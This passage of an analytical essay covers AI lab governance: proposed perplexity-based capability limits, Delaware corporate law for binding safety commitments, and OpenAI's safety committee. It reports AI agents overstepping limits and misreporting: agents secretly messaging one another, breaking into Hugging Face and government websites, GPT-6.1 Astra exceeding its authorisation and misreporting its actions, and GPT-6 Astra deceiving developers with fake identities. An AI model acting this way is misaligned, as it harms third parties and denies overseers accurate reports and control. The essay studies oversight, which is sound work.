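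### Altman and Brockman's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits together. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. According to Constantin, these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make that commitment. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious labs from being left behind.

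At a staff meeting in September, Altman had already raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The November proposal went further by suggesting a way to measure progress. But it can't bind anyone until labs settle what it left open: where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, and what would happen to a lab that doesn't.

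The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. After pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, a lab records the probability the model gives to each word fragment that actually comes next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record on this measure. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1, as if the model were choosing among 2.1 equally likely fragments instead of 2.7.

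Pachocki wants labs to commit not to cross a common limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. A numerical limit is harder to dispute than a judgment that a model is safe enough. The limit would also apply before release, so a lab couldn't avoid it by keeping a model for internal use.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Each lab measures it on its own private code, so the scores aren't comparable. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same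 loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. A cap on pretraining would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models overall (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If the same is true of the leading labs' models, a cap could at most roughly halve the pace, so a year's progress would take about 23 months. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to those labs, and labs under a cap would probably put more effort into methods it doesn't restrict, which would shorten the delay.

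Private code looks like an easier problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test data. They worry more about cheating. For example, a lab could train a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would be nearly as useful as before, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. An auditor would catch that trick, but catching subtler ones might require reading the lab's training code and data, or retraining the model to bring out abilities the lab had hidden.

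They also point out that labs could keep discovering better training methods under the cap, then use them all at once when it was lifted or one lab broke it. Rivals could steal the methods in the meantime. A lab that stopped alone would face the same danger, since its discoveries could leak to labs that hadn't stopped.

Some of these problems would be smaller if labs capped the computing power they spend on making models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition of this work that reasonable experts would apply in the same way and that still works when companies relabel projects to escape it. Counting everything a lab does would be simplest, but it would discourage safety research, so they exempt some work. They accept that the rule will sometimes count harmless projects, because missing a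 dangerous one is worse.

Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity cap, even an incomplete one, provided a reasonable third party judges whether labs comply. Pachocki's essay names no such judge, but Kaplan discusses outside evaluators working inside the labs, who could at least compare scores on the same test. Without such evaluators, a lab that stopped at the agreed limit would have to trust its rivals' claims that they had stopped too.

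## What company law lets directors promise

A lab that commits to stopping, alone or alongside its rivals, has to make the promise in a form its leaders can't later revoke. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the options depend largely on the law of Delaware, the state where most large American companies are incorporated.

### Who decides in a Delaware company

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board of directors manages the company or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the company's charter (the founding document it files with the state) provides otherwise. The board normally acts by majority vote and leaves most decisions to officers, such as the chief executive. A chief executive who approves a release is therefore using authority that the board has delegated and can take back.

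The board can also delegate nearly all of its powers to a committee of directors. Under current law, a lab's board could let a safety committee block any release. But the full board could abolish the committee as quickly as it created it, and only directors can sit on it. To give the board's own power over releases to someone who isn't a director, a lab would have to write that into its charter.

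Courts rarely question directors' decisions. Under the business judgment rule, if directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake, judges presume they were serving the company and don't ask whether the decision was wise. Directors may rely in good faith on reports from officers and carefully chosen experts. The Delaware Code also lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

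These protections cover directors who withhold a model as well as those who release one. Directors who withhold a lucrative model because it might help terrorists can easily argue that they were protecting the company from lawsuits and disgrace. Even in an ordinary company, a cautious board can't plausibly claim that company law forced it to release a model.

### Whether a board can bind its successors

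A board generally can't bind its successors by its own vote, because a later majority can repeal whatever an earlier one resolved. In the Quickturn case of 1998, directors facing a hostile takeover adopted a rule that barred any newly elected board, for six months, from removing the company's takeover defence. The Delaware Supreme Court struck the rule down because it took away power that section 141(a) gives every board.

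A waiting period meant to make a safety framework harder to weaken probably does not bind later boards. If a board resolves that looser rules take effect only after 90 days, the next board can repeal both the waiting period and the safety rule it protects in the same meeting. A court would probably not enforce a clause forbidding repeal.

However, boards do bind their successors by contract. New directors can't break a ten-year data centre lease without paying for it. A charter also binds later boards, since directors can't normally amend it alone. A safety promise meant to outlast the directors who made it therefore needs to be in the charter or a contract.

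### Six ways to make the promise

The table runs roughly from the easiest promise to undo to the hardest.

| Instrument | Who can change it | Who can sue over a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Executive policy | The chief executive, unless the board has reserved the decision | Usually nobody, unless a law makes the policy enforceable |
| Board resolution | A majority of directors at a meeting | The company, or shareholders on its behalf |
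| Bylaw | Shareholders, and also directors if the charter allows it | The company or its shareholders |
| Charter provision | The board proposes a change and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it | Shareholders, the company and sometimes the state attorney general |
| Special share class | As for the charter, plus a majority of that class | Holders of the class |
| Contract with an outsider | The company and the other party together | The other party |

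A board resolution is enough to bind a chief executive who doesn't control the board. The other instruments also protect the promise from the board.

Bylaws, a company's internal rules of procedure, are of limited use for binding directors to withhold a model. In 2008 the Delaware Supreme Court held that bylaws should govern how directors reach a decision, not dictate what they decide. A bylaw could require the safety committee to vote before each release, or allow only the board to dismiss the safety officer, which would close one of the gaps in Anthropic's policy. A bylaw that banned a type of model would be open to challenge.

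A charter can go further by making its terms depend on outside facts, including "a determination or action by any person or body", if it explains clearly how those facts affect the terms. A lab's charter could forbid the release of any model that a named institute had found too dangerous. The institute, rather than the lab's leaders, would judge whether a model was too dangerous, and it could update its tests without a charter amendment.

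If the release then exceeded the powers in the company's charter, it would not automatically be invalid. But under section 124 of the Delaware Code, a shareholder could ask a court to stop it, the company could sue the directors or officers responsible, and the attorney general could seek an order stopping unauthorised business. Any of them would need to know about the release beforehand to prevent it.

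A charter can also make its own terms harder to change. If it allows a high-risk release only when six of seven directors agree, section 242 of the Delaware Code requires six directors, as well as a shareholder vote, to remove that requirement. Without this protection, four directors and a majority of the shares could remove it.

The Delaware Code lets a charter give a class of shares almost any voting rights, so a lab could issue a single share with a veto over dangerous releases to an independent foundation. The lab couldn't weaken those rights by amending its charter unless the foundation agreed. Anthropic uses a special class of shares to let its trust elect directors.

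The charter would have to describe the veto as a right of that particular share, because Delaware courts read the protection narrowly. When Fox Corporation changed its charter to shield officers from some lawsuits, holders of its non-voting shares lost some of their ability to sue. The court held that they weren't entitled to a separate vote on the change, because the ability to sue was not a special right of their class.

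A contractual promise to withhold a model does little if the other party won't enforce it. An investor who would profit from a release might waive the promise for a small fee, like the third person in Schelling's example of the house buyer. OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general avoid this problem, since public officials don't profit from a release. A contract should also entitle the other party to seek a court order stopping the release. If a court would award only $100 million in damages, a lab could break its promise, release a model worth $2 billion and still come out far ahead.

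### The Moelis case and section 122(18)

Until recently, it was unclear how much authority a board could give up by contract. When the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, it agreed to get the consent of its founder, Ken Moelis, for 18 categories of company action, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026). A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, ruled that several of the terms took too much authority from the board. The court accepted that the same terms would have been valid in the company's charter, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026).

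Delaware's legislature changed the law within months. Section 122(18) now allows a company to promise a current or prospective shareholder that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies". The change took effect on 1 August 2024 and covers older contracts too, but not lawsuits already under way, as Zeberkiewicz (2024) explains in *2024 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law*.

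The Moelis lawsuit therefore continued under the old law, and in January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling without deciding whether the terms were valid. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, explain that the case depended on whether the terms were void or voidable. A company can never lawfully carry out a void act, and nothing can make it valid later. A voidable act is within the company's power but was done in the wrong way.

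Moelis could have put the terms in its charter, so they were at most voidable, and the fund had sued about six years too late. In May 2026 the court decided a similar case about BRP Group. The shareholder conceded that the Moelis decision barred her challenge to the terms as written, according to *Stockholders Agreement Challenge Ends Like Moelis* (2026).

Under current law, a lab could promise a shareholder that it won't release certain models without the approval of an outside safety body. The safety body apparently wouldn't need to own shares, because the statute doesn't limit whose consent a contract can require. A foundation could also buy one share and sign the contract itself.

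The contract couldn't contradict the charter or include anything that Delaware law would forbid in a charter. It also wouldn't free the directors from their duties to the company because, as a Delaware court put it, corporate law "permits only limited fiduciary tailoring". Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026) notes that shareholders may still be able to challenge how a company applies such terms in a particular case, even when it is too late to challenge the terms themselves. Using a safety veto could therefore lead to a lawsuit even if the veto itself were valid.

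The new law can also weaken a board's power to refuse. The Moelis agreement gave a founder vetoes over his board. A lab's founder could get similar control over the safety committee's budget or the choice of chief executive.

A contract can also deter a board from dismissing a founder by making it very expensive. *Delaware Chancery Decision Finds CEO Employment Agreement was a Stockholder Agreement* (2026) describes a dispute between Masimo and its founder, Joe Kiani. His employment agreement promised him $35 million and shares worth about 5 per cent of the company if he lost his position as chair. At a lab worth $500 billion, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $25 billion.

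The court treated Kiani's agreement as a contract under section 122(18) because it governed who controlled the company. The court left the question of whether the deal was proper to California, where the contract required the parties to settle disputes. Contracts under the section can also provide for arbitration, so a dispute over a lab's safety veto might take place in private.

### What public benefit status adds

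OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company with a wider purpose than making money. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code, their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company, and the public benefit named in the charter. They can therefore treat danger to outsiders as a reason to withhold a model, without having to argue that the harm would eventually hurt shareholders.

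But the statute doesn't rank these interests. A director meets the duty by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. This protection, known as a safe harbour, applies equally whether a board withholds a risky model or releases it. Owning shares usually doesn't make a director "interested" for this purpose, although it is partly what creates the financial conflict described earlier.

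The statute lets only shareholders sue to enforce the duty, not the people at risk, and those suing must together own at least 2 per cent of the company. At an unlisted lab worth $500 billion, that would be $10 billion in shares. If the company's shares trade on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth is enough. Listing the shares would therefore allow far more people to sue, but they would all be investors, and some might complain that the board had been too cautious with their money.

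The company must also report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing*, a case about the sale of such a company. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price for shareholders. Gibson Dunn reports that the court held this standard did not apply to directors of a public benefit corporation, and dismissed all the claims against them under the safe harbour. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* adds that the court alluded to the possibility of closer scrutiny in such sales.

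Drakes Landing supports directors who give up money for a public purpose. It gives little help to anyone who wants to force them to do so, because the protection that defeated these claims would also apply to a claim that a board had released a model too readily.

A lab could strengthen the duty through its charter. Directors who fail to balance the three interests aren't normally considered disloyal unless they have a conflict of interest, but the statute lets a charter treat that failure as disloyalty. Directors could then be personally liable for damages. They would still decide how to balance the interests, so this would be less direct than a charter term that forbade particular releases. Shareholders and the board could also remove the public benefit status by an ordinary charter amendment, unless the charter required a larger vote.

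### The duty to monitor

Directors of every Delaware company must also make a good-faith effort to learn about serious problems. This duty comes from the Caremark case of 1996, which involved illegal payments by a health-care company. Directors breach it if they set up no system for reporting such problems, or have one and consciously ignore it. Courts later classed such a breach as disloyalty, so a charter can't excuse directors from paying damages for it.

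Shareholders nearly always lost these cases until Marchand v. Barnhill in 2019. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. According to the lawsuit, the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it, even though ice cream was the company's whole business. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead.

The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and had treated the first crash mainly as a public-relations problem. The court let the main claims proceed, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing.

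Model safety is arguably as central to an AI lab as food safety is to an ice cream maker. A lab's directors would take a legal risk if they never asked for the results of dangerous-capability tests, or heard about them only when the chief executive chose to mention them.

But once the directors have the results, the duty places few limits on what they decide. In a 2009 case about Citigroup, shareholders argued that the directors had ignored warnings about the bank's exposure to risky mortgages. The court dismissed those claims because deciding how much business risk to take is part of a director's job.

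Suppose two labs release equally dangerous models and both cause disasters. One board never asked about the danger. The other read the test results, listened to the safety team's objections and voted for release. The first board would be much more exposed to an oversight claim, although the second lab's victims would be no better off. Any damages from such a claim would normally go to the company, not the victims.

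The duty would become more useful if legislators set firmer rules for AI. Directors may take business risks, but they may not knowingly break the law to make a profit. If a statute banned a release, a board that knowingly allowed the release would breach both the statute and its duty of loyalty.

### Companies with a controlling founder

Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, also develop frontier models, but neither is a public benefit corporation. Their founders hold shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, as do Larry Page and Sergey Brin together at Alphabet.

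In a Delaware company such as Alphabet, shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove directors without giving a reason. They can also rewrite the bylaws and approve most charter amendments. Alphabet's board could decide to withhold a model and bar its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from overriding the decision, but the founders could replace the directors with people who would reverse it. Mark Zuckerberg is both Meta's chief executive and its controlling shareholder, so a similar decision by Meta's directors would last only until he chose to replace them.

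A controlling founder can also protect a cautious decision. Investors who wanted a release couldn't vote out a board that the founder supported. But the decision would still depend on one person's judgment, or two people's at Alphabet. To bind controlling founders, a company would need a contract with someone outside their control, or a veto share held by such a person.

A controlling shareholder may also be able to move the company out of Delaware. The law firm Morris James (2026) describes a lawsuit over a company's move to Nevada under its controlling shareholder, Gregory Maffei. Shareholders argued that the move would protect him and the directors from future lawsuits, and asked the court to review whether it was fair. The Delaware Supreme Court held that, on the facts alleged, the move did not give Maffei or the directors a special benefit that would justify that review. A charter that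 restricts dangerous releases should therefore require the same high vote for a merger or a move to another state.

### A mandatory safety committee

Boards could create stronger safety committees now, but they don't have to. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose that state corporate law require one at every AI startup. They examined OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and concluded that their unusual structures had not prevented conflicts of interest and boardroom disputes. A standard committee, they argue, would make safety a priority for the board without another experimental structure.

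Fan and Nguyen base their proposed AI committee on the audit committee that oversees a listed company's accounts. It would have three members, all independent directors with expertise in AI safety. They would consult experts inside and outside the company, recommend a compliance framework to the board, and require regular audits. Fan and Nguyen admit that this would cost startups money they need to build models, but consider the danger serious enough to justify the expense.

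The committee would make it harder for directors to remain ignorant. If it warned the board about a model, the minutes would show that the board knew. But the minutes could also help the directors in court by showing that they had listened before approving the release.

A bigger weakness is that the committee would review and recommend but have no stated power to block a release. On a board of nine, the other six directors could outvote the committee's three members. A legislature could fix this by making the committee's refusal final unless an outside body overturned it.

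The members' independence would also be fragile. Fan and Nguyen write that venture capital firms often control the boards of the startups they invest in, and through them the hiring and firing of senior managers. The same investors could choose the three safety directors and decline to re-elect any who cost them too much money. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association publish a list of candidates, which might help startups find experts but would give investors' representatives a role in choosing their overseers. Someone with no stake in the profits could instead hold a separate class of shares that carries the right to elect the safety directors.

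A requirement in one state's company law would also give labs a reason to move to another state. A federal rule would prevent that, but one limited to startups would still not cover Alphabet or Meta, where the founders' votes make a board's refusal especially easy to undo.

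## OpenAI: formal powers to stop a release and how they were used

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had unusually strong legal powers over its chief executive. A nonprofit controlled the company, and the nonprofit's directors answered to no shareholders. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat and no vote in choosing directors. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, stating without examples that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

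Nobody had the authority to overrule the directors' decision to dismiss Altman, but staff, investors and Microsoft could put enough pressure on them to reverse it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned and the board resigned, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Their departure would have left OpenAI with almost no staff. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been planning a share sale that valued it at about $86 billion. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

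The crisis is an imperfect guide to what would happen if the board blocked a release. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI blamed a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety. Staff and investors would also find a month's delay to a model much easier to accept than the loss of a popular chief executive. But if a chief executive ignored the board's refusal, the directors' last resort would be dismissal, and people at OpenAI now know that a dismissal may be reversed.

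The directors had also lacked information. One of them, Helen Toner, later said that the board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022. If so, the board found out too late to block the release.

### How the safety committee got its powers

In December 2023, less than a month after Altman's return, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which let leadership decide on releases and gave the board the power to reverse those decisions. The board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as one of its first members, so the committee could hardly act as a check on him. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a release over safety concerns.

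At that point the board could have abolished the committee or cut back its powers without telling anyone. This changed in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, each set conditions for not opposing the plan. Delaware's conditions are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and California's are in a signed contract, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

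The table applies the five questions about binding refusals to the committee's powers under these agreements.

| Question | What the agreements provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges whether to refuse? | The committee, which can halt a release even when "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it | What counts as a safety or security issue |
| Who can override it? | Not the executives; the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" by contract | Whether the committee's silence counts as approval |
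| Who can change its powers? | The nonprofit's board, after telling California in advance | How far in advance |
| Who can dismiss its members? | Not specified | Whether members have any protection from removal |
| Who can enforce it? | California, in the San Francisco Superior Court | Whether anyone outside government could sue |

Under these terms, the committee's refusal is binding because leadership can't overrule it alone. The committee can also refuse without showing that a model has crossed any threshold, so leadership can't overturn a refusal by disputing a test score.

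It is less clear whether a release goes ahead unless the committee acts to stop it. An approval right would normally require the company to wait for the committee's approval. But California's agreement defines this right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and OpenAI has not published a description of that practice or the contract that creates the right.

The committee's power over training is also uncertain. It oversees model development as well as deployment, so it can probably demand changes to how OpenAI trains and tests its models. But the strongest measure mentioned in the agreements is halting a release, and neither agreement explicitly lets the committee stop a training run.

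On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits, which directors of a public benefit corporation would normally have to weigh. This removes one bad reason for a release, but the mission is broad enough that a director could sincerely argue that releasing a powerful hacking model serves humanity because it helps defenders find flaws before criminals do.

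Neither side can end California's agreement without the other's consent, which makes it much harder to escape than a safety framework that a company can rewrite. But the attorney general mostly has a right to be notified of decisions, not to veto them. For instance, the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control. The state couldn't block the change on its own, but it could use that time to ask a court to intervene.

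### Who sits on the committee and what it has done

The agreements bar the committee's chair from the company's board but allow its other members to sit on it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, reported that in September 2026 nine of the nonprofit's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Those nine therefore have to ignore profit when a safety issue comes up and consider it in most other business. OpenAI had promised to appoint, by late October, a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, but it had not done so a month before the deadline.

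Not For Private Gain also found that six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two who joined in July 2026 run the digital bank Nubank and the bank BNY, which both use OpenAI's products. Adam D'Angelo, who was on the committee when Kolter became chair, runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. Customers may want new models quickly, but they also have reason to want safe ones. California's agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

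The nonprofit has a large financial interest in the company. It received about 26 per cent of the shares in the restructuring, then worth $130 billion, and the stake has since grown to nearly $200 billion. If blocking a release reduced OpenAI's value by 5 per cent, the nonprofit would lose about $10 billion. The rule that directors may consider only the mission is meant to keep such losses out of their decisions, but it is hard to prove what influenced a director's vote. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond when asked for details of how it would protect the nonprofit's independence.

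The best evidence that the committee has real power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models before their final review. He said nobody had pushed back. This suggests that the committee reviews at least some models before release and that executives have waited for it. Neither formal request could have concerned Astra or GPT-6.1 Astra, because Kolter testified months before OpenAI stopped work on either. The length of the delays and the reasons for them aren't public.

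The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". But California's agreement obliges the company to supply the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board has the final say on what is reasonable.

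### Missed signs before the Hugging Face incident

The committee can use its powers only if someone notices a problem and tells the committee in time. OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble two months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but did not understand how serious they were.

The models were running as agents, which could carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but in May they began leaving one another messages. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's employees did not know about this message board. According to Not For Private Gain, one team noticed it in May but did not grasp its significance. On 27 June, staff investigating suspicious activity traced it to a test of the models' hacking skills, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". When the agents crashed an internal server on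 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later.

The agents then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack and reported it to the police.

Giving the committee more authority would probably not have prevented this. Staff could have stopped the test in June without asking any director, but they decided they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI had reserved the monitors that read the models' reasoning for the work it considered most dangerous, so they were not running on these tests. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that watching agents' logs closely is a basic part of monitoring them.

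Under a new OpenAI rule, staff should pause work when they can't quickly rule out a serious alarm. The rule might have changed the decision in June, but it applies only when a monitor raises an alarm, so it would have had no effect without the wider monitoring that OpenAI introduced at the same time.

The agreements with the attorneys general don't solve this problem either. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and must receive whatever safety information the company gives its board. If executives don't know about an incident or don't tell the board, he won't be told either. It isn't public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs, though OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

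### The August slowdown

OpenAI slowed its work in August 2026 for two separate reasons. The break-in led to the two-week training pause and the longer hold on its largest run. OpenAI also slowed work on Astra, a model that had not taken part in the attack, because it could not rule out a Critical rating for that model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that the company announced this second slowdown within a day of reaching that conclusion.

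OpenAI's three posts about these decisions, from 7 August to 1 September, don't name the decision-maker or mention the Safety and Security Committee. Axios reported that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown on Astra. But leadership still had a lot of discretion, because the framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model needed. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level, and Not For Private Gain complains that the company had to improvise them instead.

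OpenAI therefore set the standard for Astra while preparing the model for release. On 1 September it judged the safeguards good enough, and it released Astra two days later, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown. The safeguards may well have been adequate, but OpenAI was judging Astra against its own standard and stood to profit from approving it.

OpenAI reported that slowing down caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon but that the pause would affect later ones, according to an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (刘, 2026). OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities, although it regarded cybersecurity tools as a critical source of revenue, according to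 Fortune (2026).

OpenAI had reasons to keep going. Its revenue had grown 18 per cent in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed that it was falling behind Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI slowed down anyway, which counts against the view that a lab will never do so unless its closest rival does too. But the slowdown was short, and the next Astra model still came out within weeks.

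### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI halted training of its latest models again in late September, as reports of agents going rogue increased, according to Yonhap's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026). The company had just disclosed more cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

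That condition let OpenAI's leaders restart training whenever they felt confident enough, because the company did not specify which safeguards it needed or who would check them. OpenAI may have had good reason not to commit itself before it understood what had gone wrong, but outsiders couldn't tell how close it was to resuming.

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not go ahead with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But Kanchwala (2026) reported in *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the limits of its authorisation and one of how it reported its actions. These failings are more dangerous together, because a user can't correct an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports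 what it did.

The Associated Press attributed the decision to OpenAI researchers' concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Her explanation does not show whether she had the authority to stop the release herself, whether she persuaded Altman to stop it, or whether the committee took part. Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral".

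It is also unclear whether OpenAI's rules required the refusal. The Preparedness Framework tracks dangerous capabilities, whereas the two evaluations measured behaviour. But OpenAI had written that a model with hacking abilities as strong as Astra's also needed safeguards against its own unauthorised actions. If GPT-6.1 Astra was at least as capable, its poor results could have meant that its safeguards were insufficient under the framework. Otherwise, leadership went further than the rules required.

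In these evaluations, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than a model OpenAI was already selling. Requiring a new model to match one already on sale is a useful minimum standard, but a weak one if the earlier model behaves badly. On the day OpenAI announced its decision, Britain's AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than previous OpenAI models and created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, so it might behave better in real use, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI's own tests had found GPT-6 Astra to be the company's best-behaved model so far, and it stayed on the market.

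The Associated Press called the decision a delay, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) described it as a choice not to release the model, and Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) called it a cancellation. All three descriptions are defensible, because OpenAI gave up that version but, according to Jackson, planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. Customers would have to wait for a better-behaved version, and OpenAI would keep most of its investment.

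OpenAI still gave something up by refusing. It announced the refusal the day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome. But it could still sell GPT-6 Astra, along with the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models it had launched the week before. A lab whose only competitive model had failed the same evaluations would have given up far more.

By November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The refusal could still have been useful, since developers often withhold a model to fix it, but that depends on whether the problem is gone or has only become harder to see. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, said of GPT-6.1 Astra that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the cause. Better scores for GPT-6.2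 Astra on the two evaluations would therefore be weak evidence that the problem is gone. The evidence would be stronger if the model also did well on tests that its developers had never seen, run by someone outside OpenAI.

### What outsiders can infer from a stop

OpenAI's decisions in August and September 2026 are evidence that leaders who are free to choose will sometimes withhold a model despite commercial pressure. The company's leaders gave up time, money and a finished model when investors wanted faster growth.

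Safety seems unlikely to have been an excuse for a disappointing training run in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, although 刘 reports that some online commentators wondered whether labs would start using it that way. OpenAI could have postponed a weak model quietly, without telling customers that it was more prone to deception than the model they were already using. Jackson also saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. But OpenAI's test results and internal messages would be much better evidence than guesses about its motives.

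The number of releases a lab stops is a poor measure of how careful it is. Suppose one lab develops two dangerous models in a year and withholds both, while another develops eight and withholds two. Both stopped two releases, but the second lab also released six dangerous models. The two formal delays that Kolter described are similarly hard to interpret, because it isn't public how many models the committee reviewed or how many it should have delayed.

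The 2026 stops also don't show whether the committee is strong or weak. Executives might have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because they expected the committee to block it, or because the committee had privately asked them to. They might also have decided before any director heard about the problem.

Dated internal records could settle much of this by showing what the safety staff recommended, whether leadership had first wanted to proceed, and when the committee received the evidence. OpenAI could publish them some months after each decision, with sensitive details removed. The attorneys general require the company to issue a yearly public report, and Not For Private Gain asked it to disclose in the first one when and how the committee had used its powers.

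### California's lawsuit

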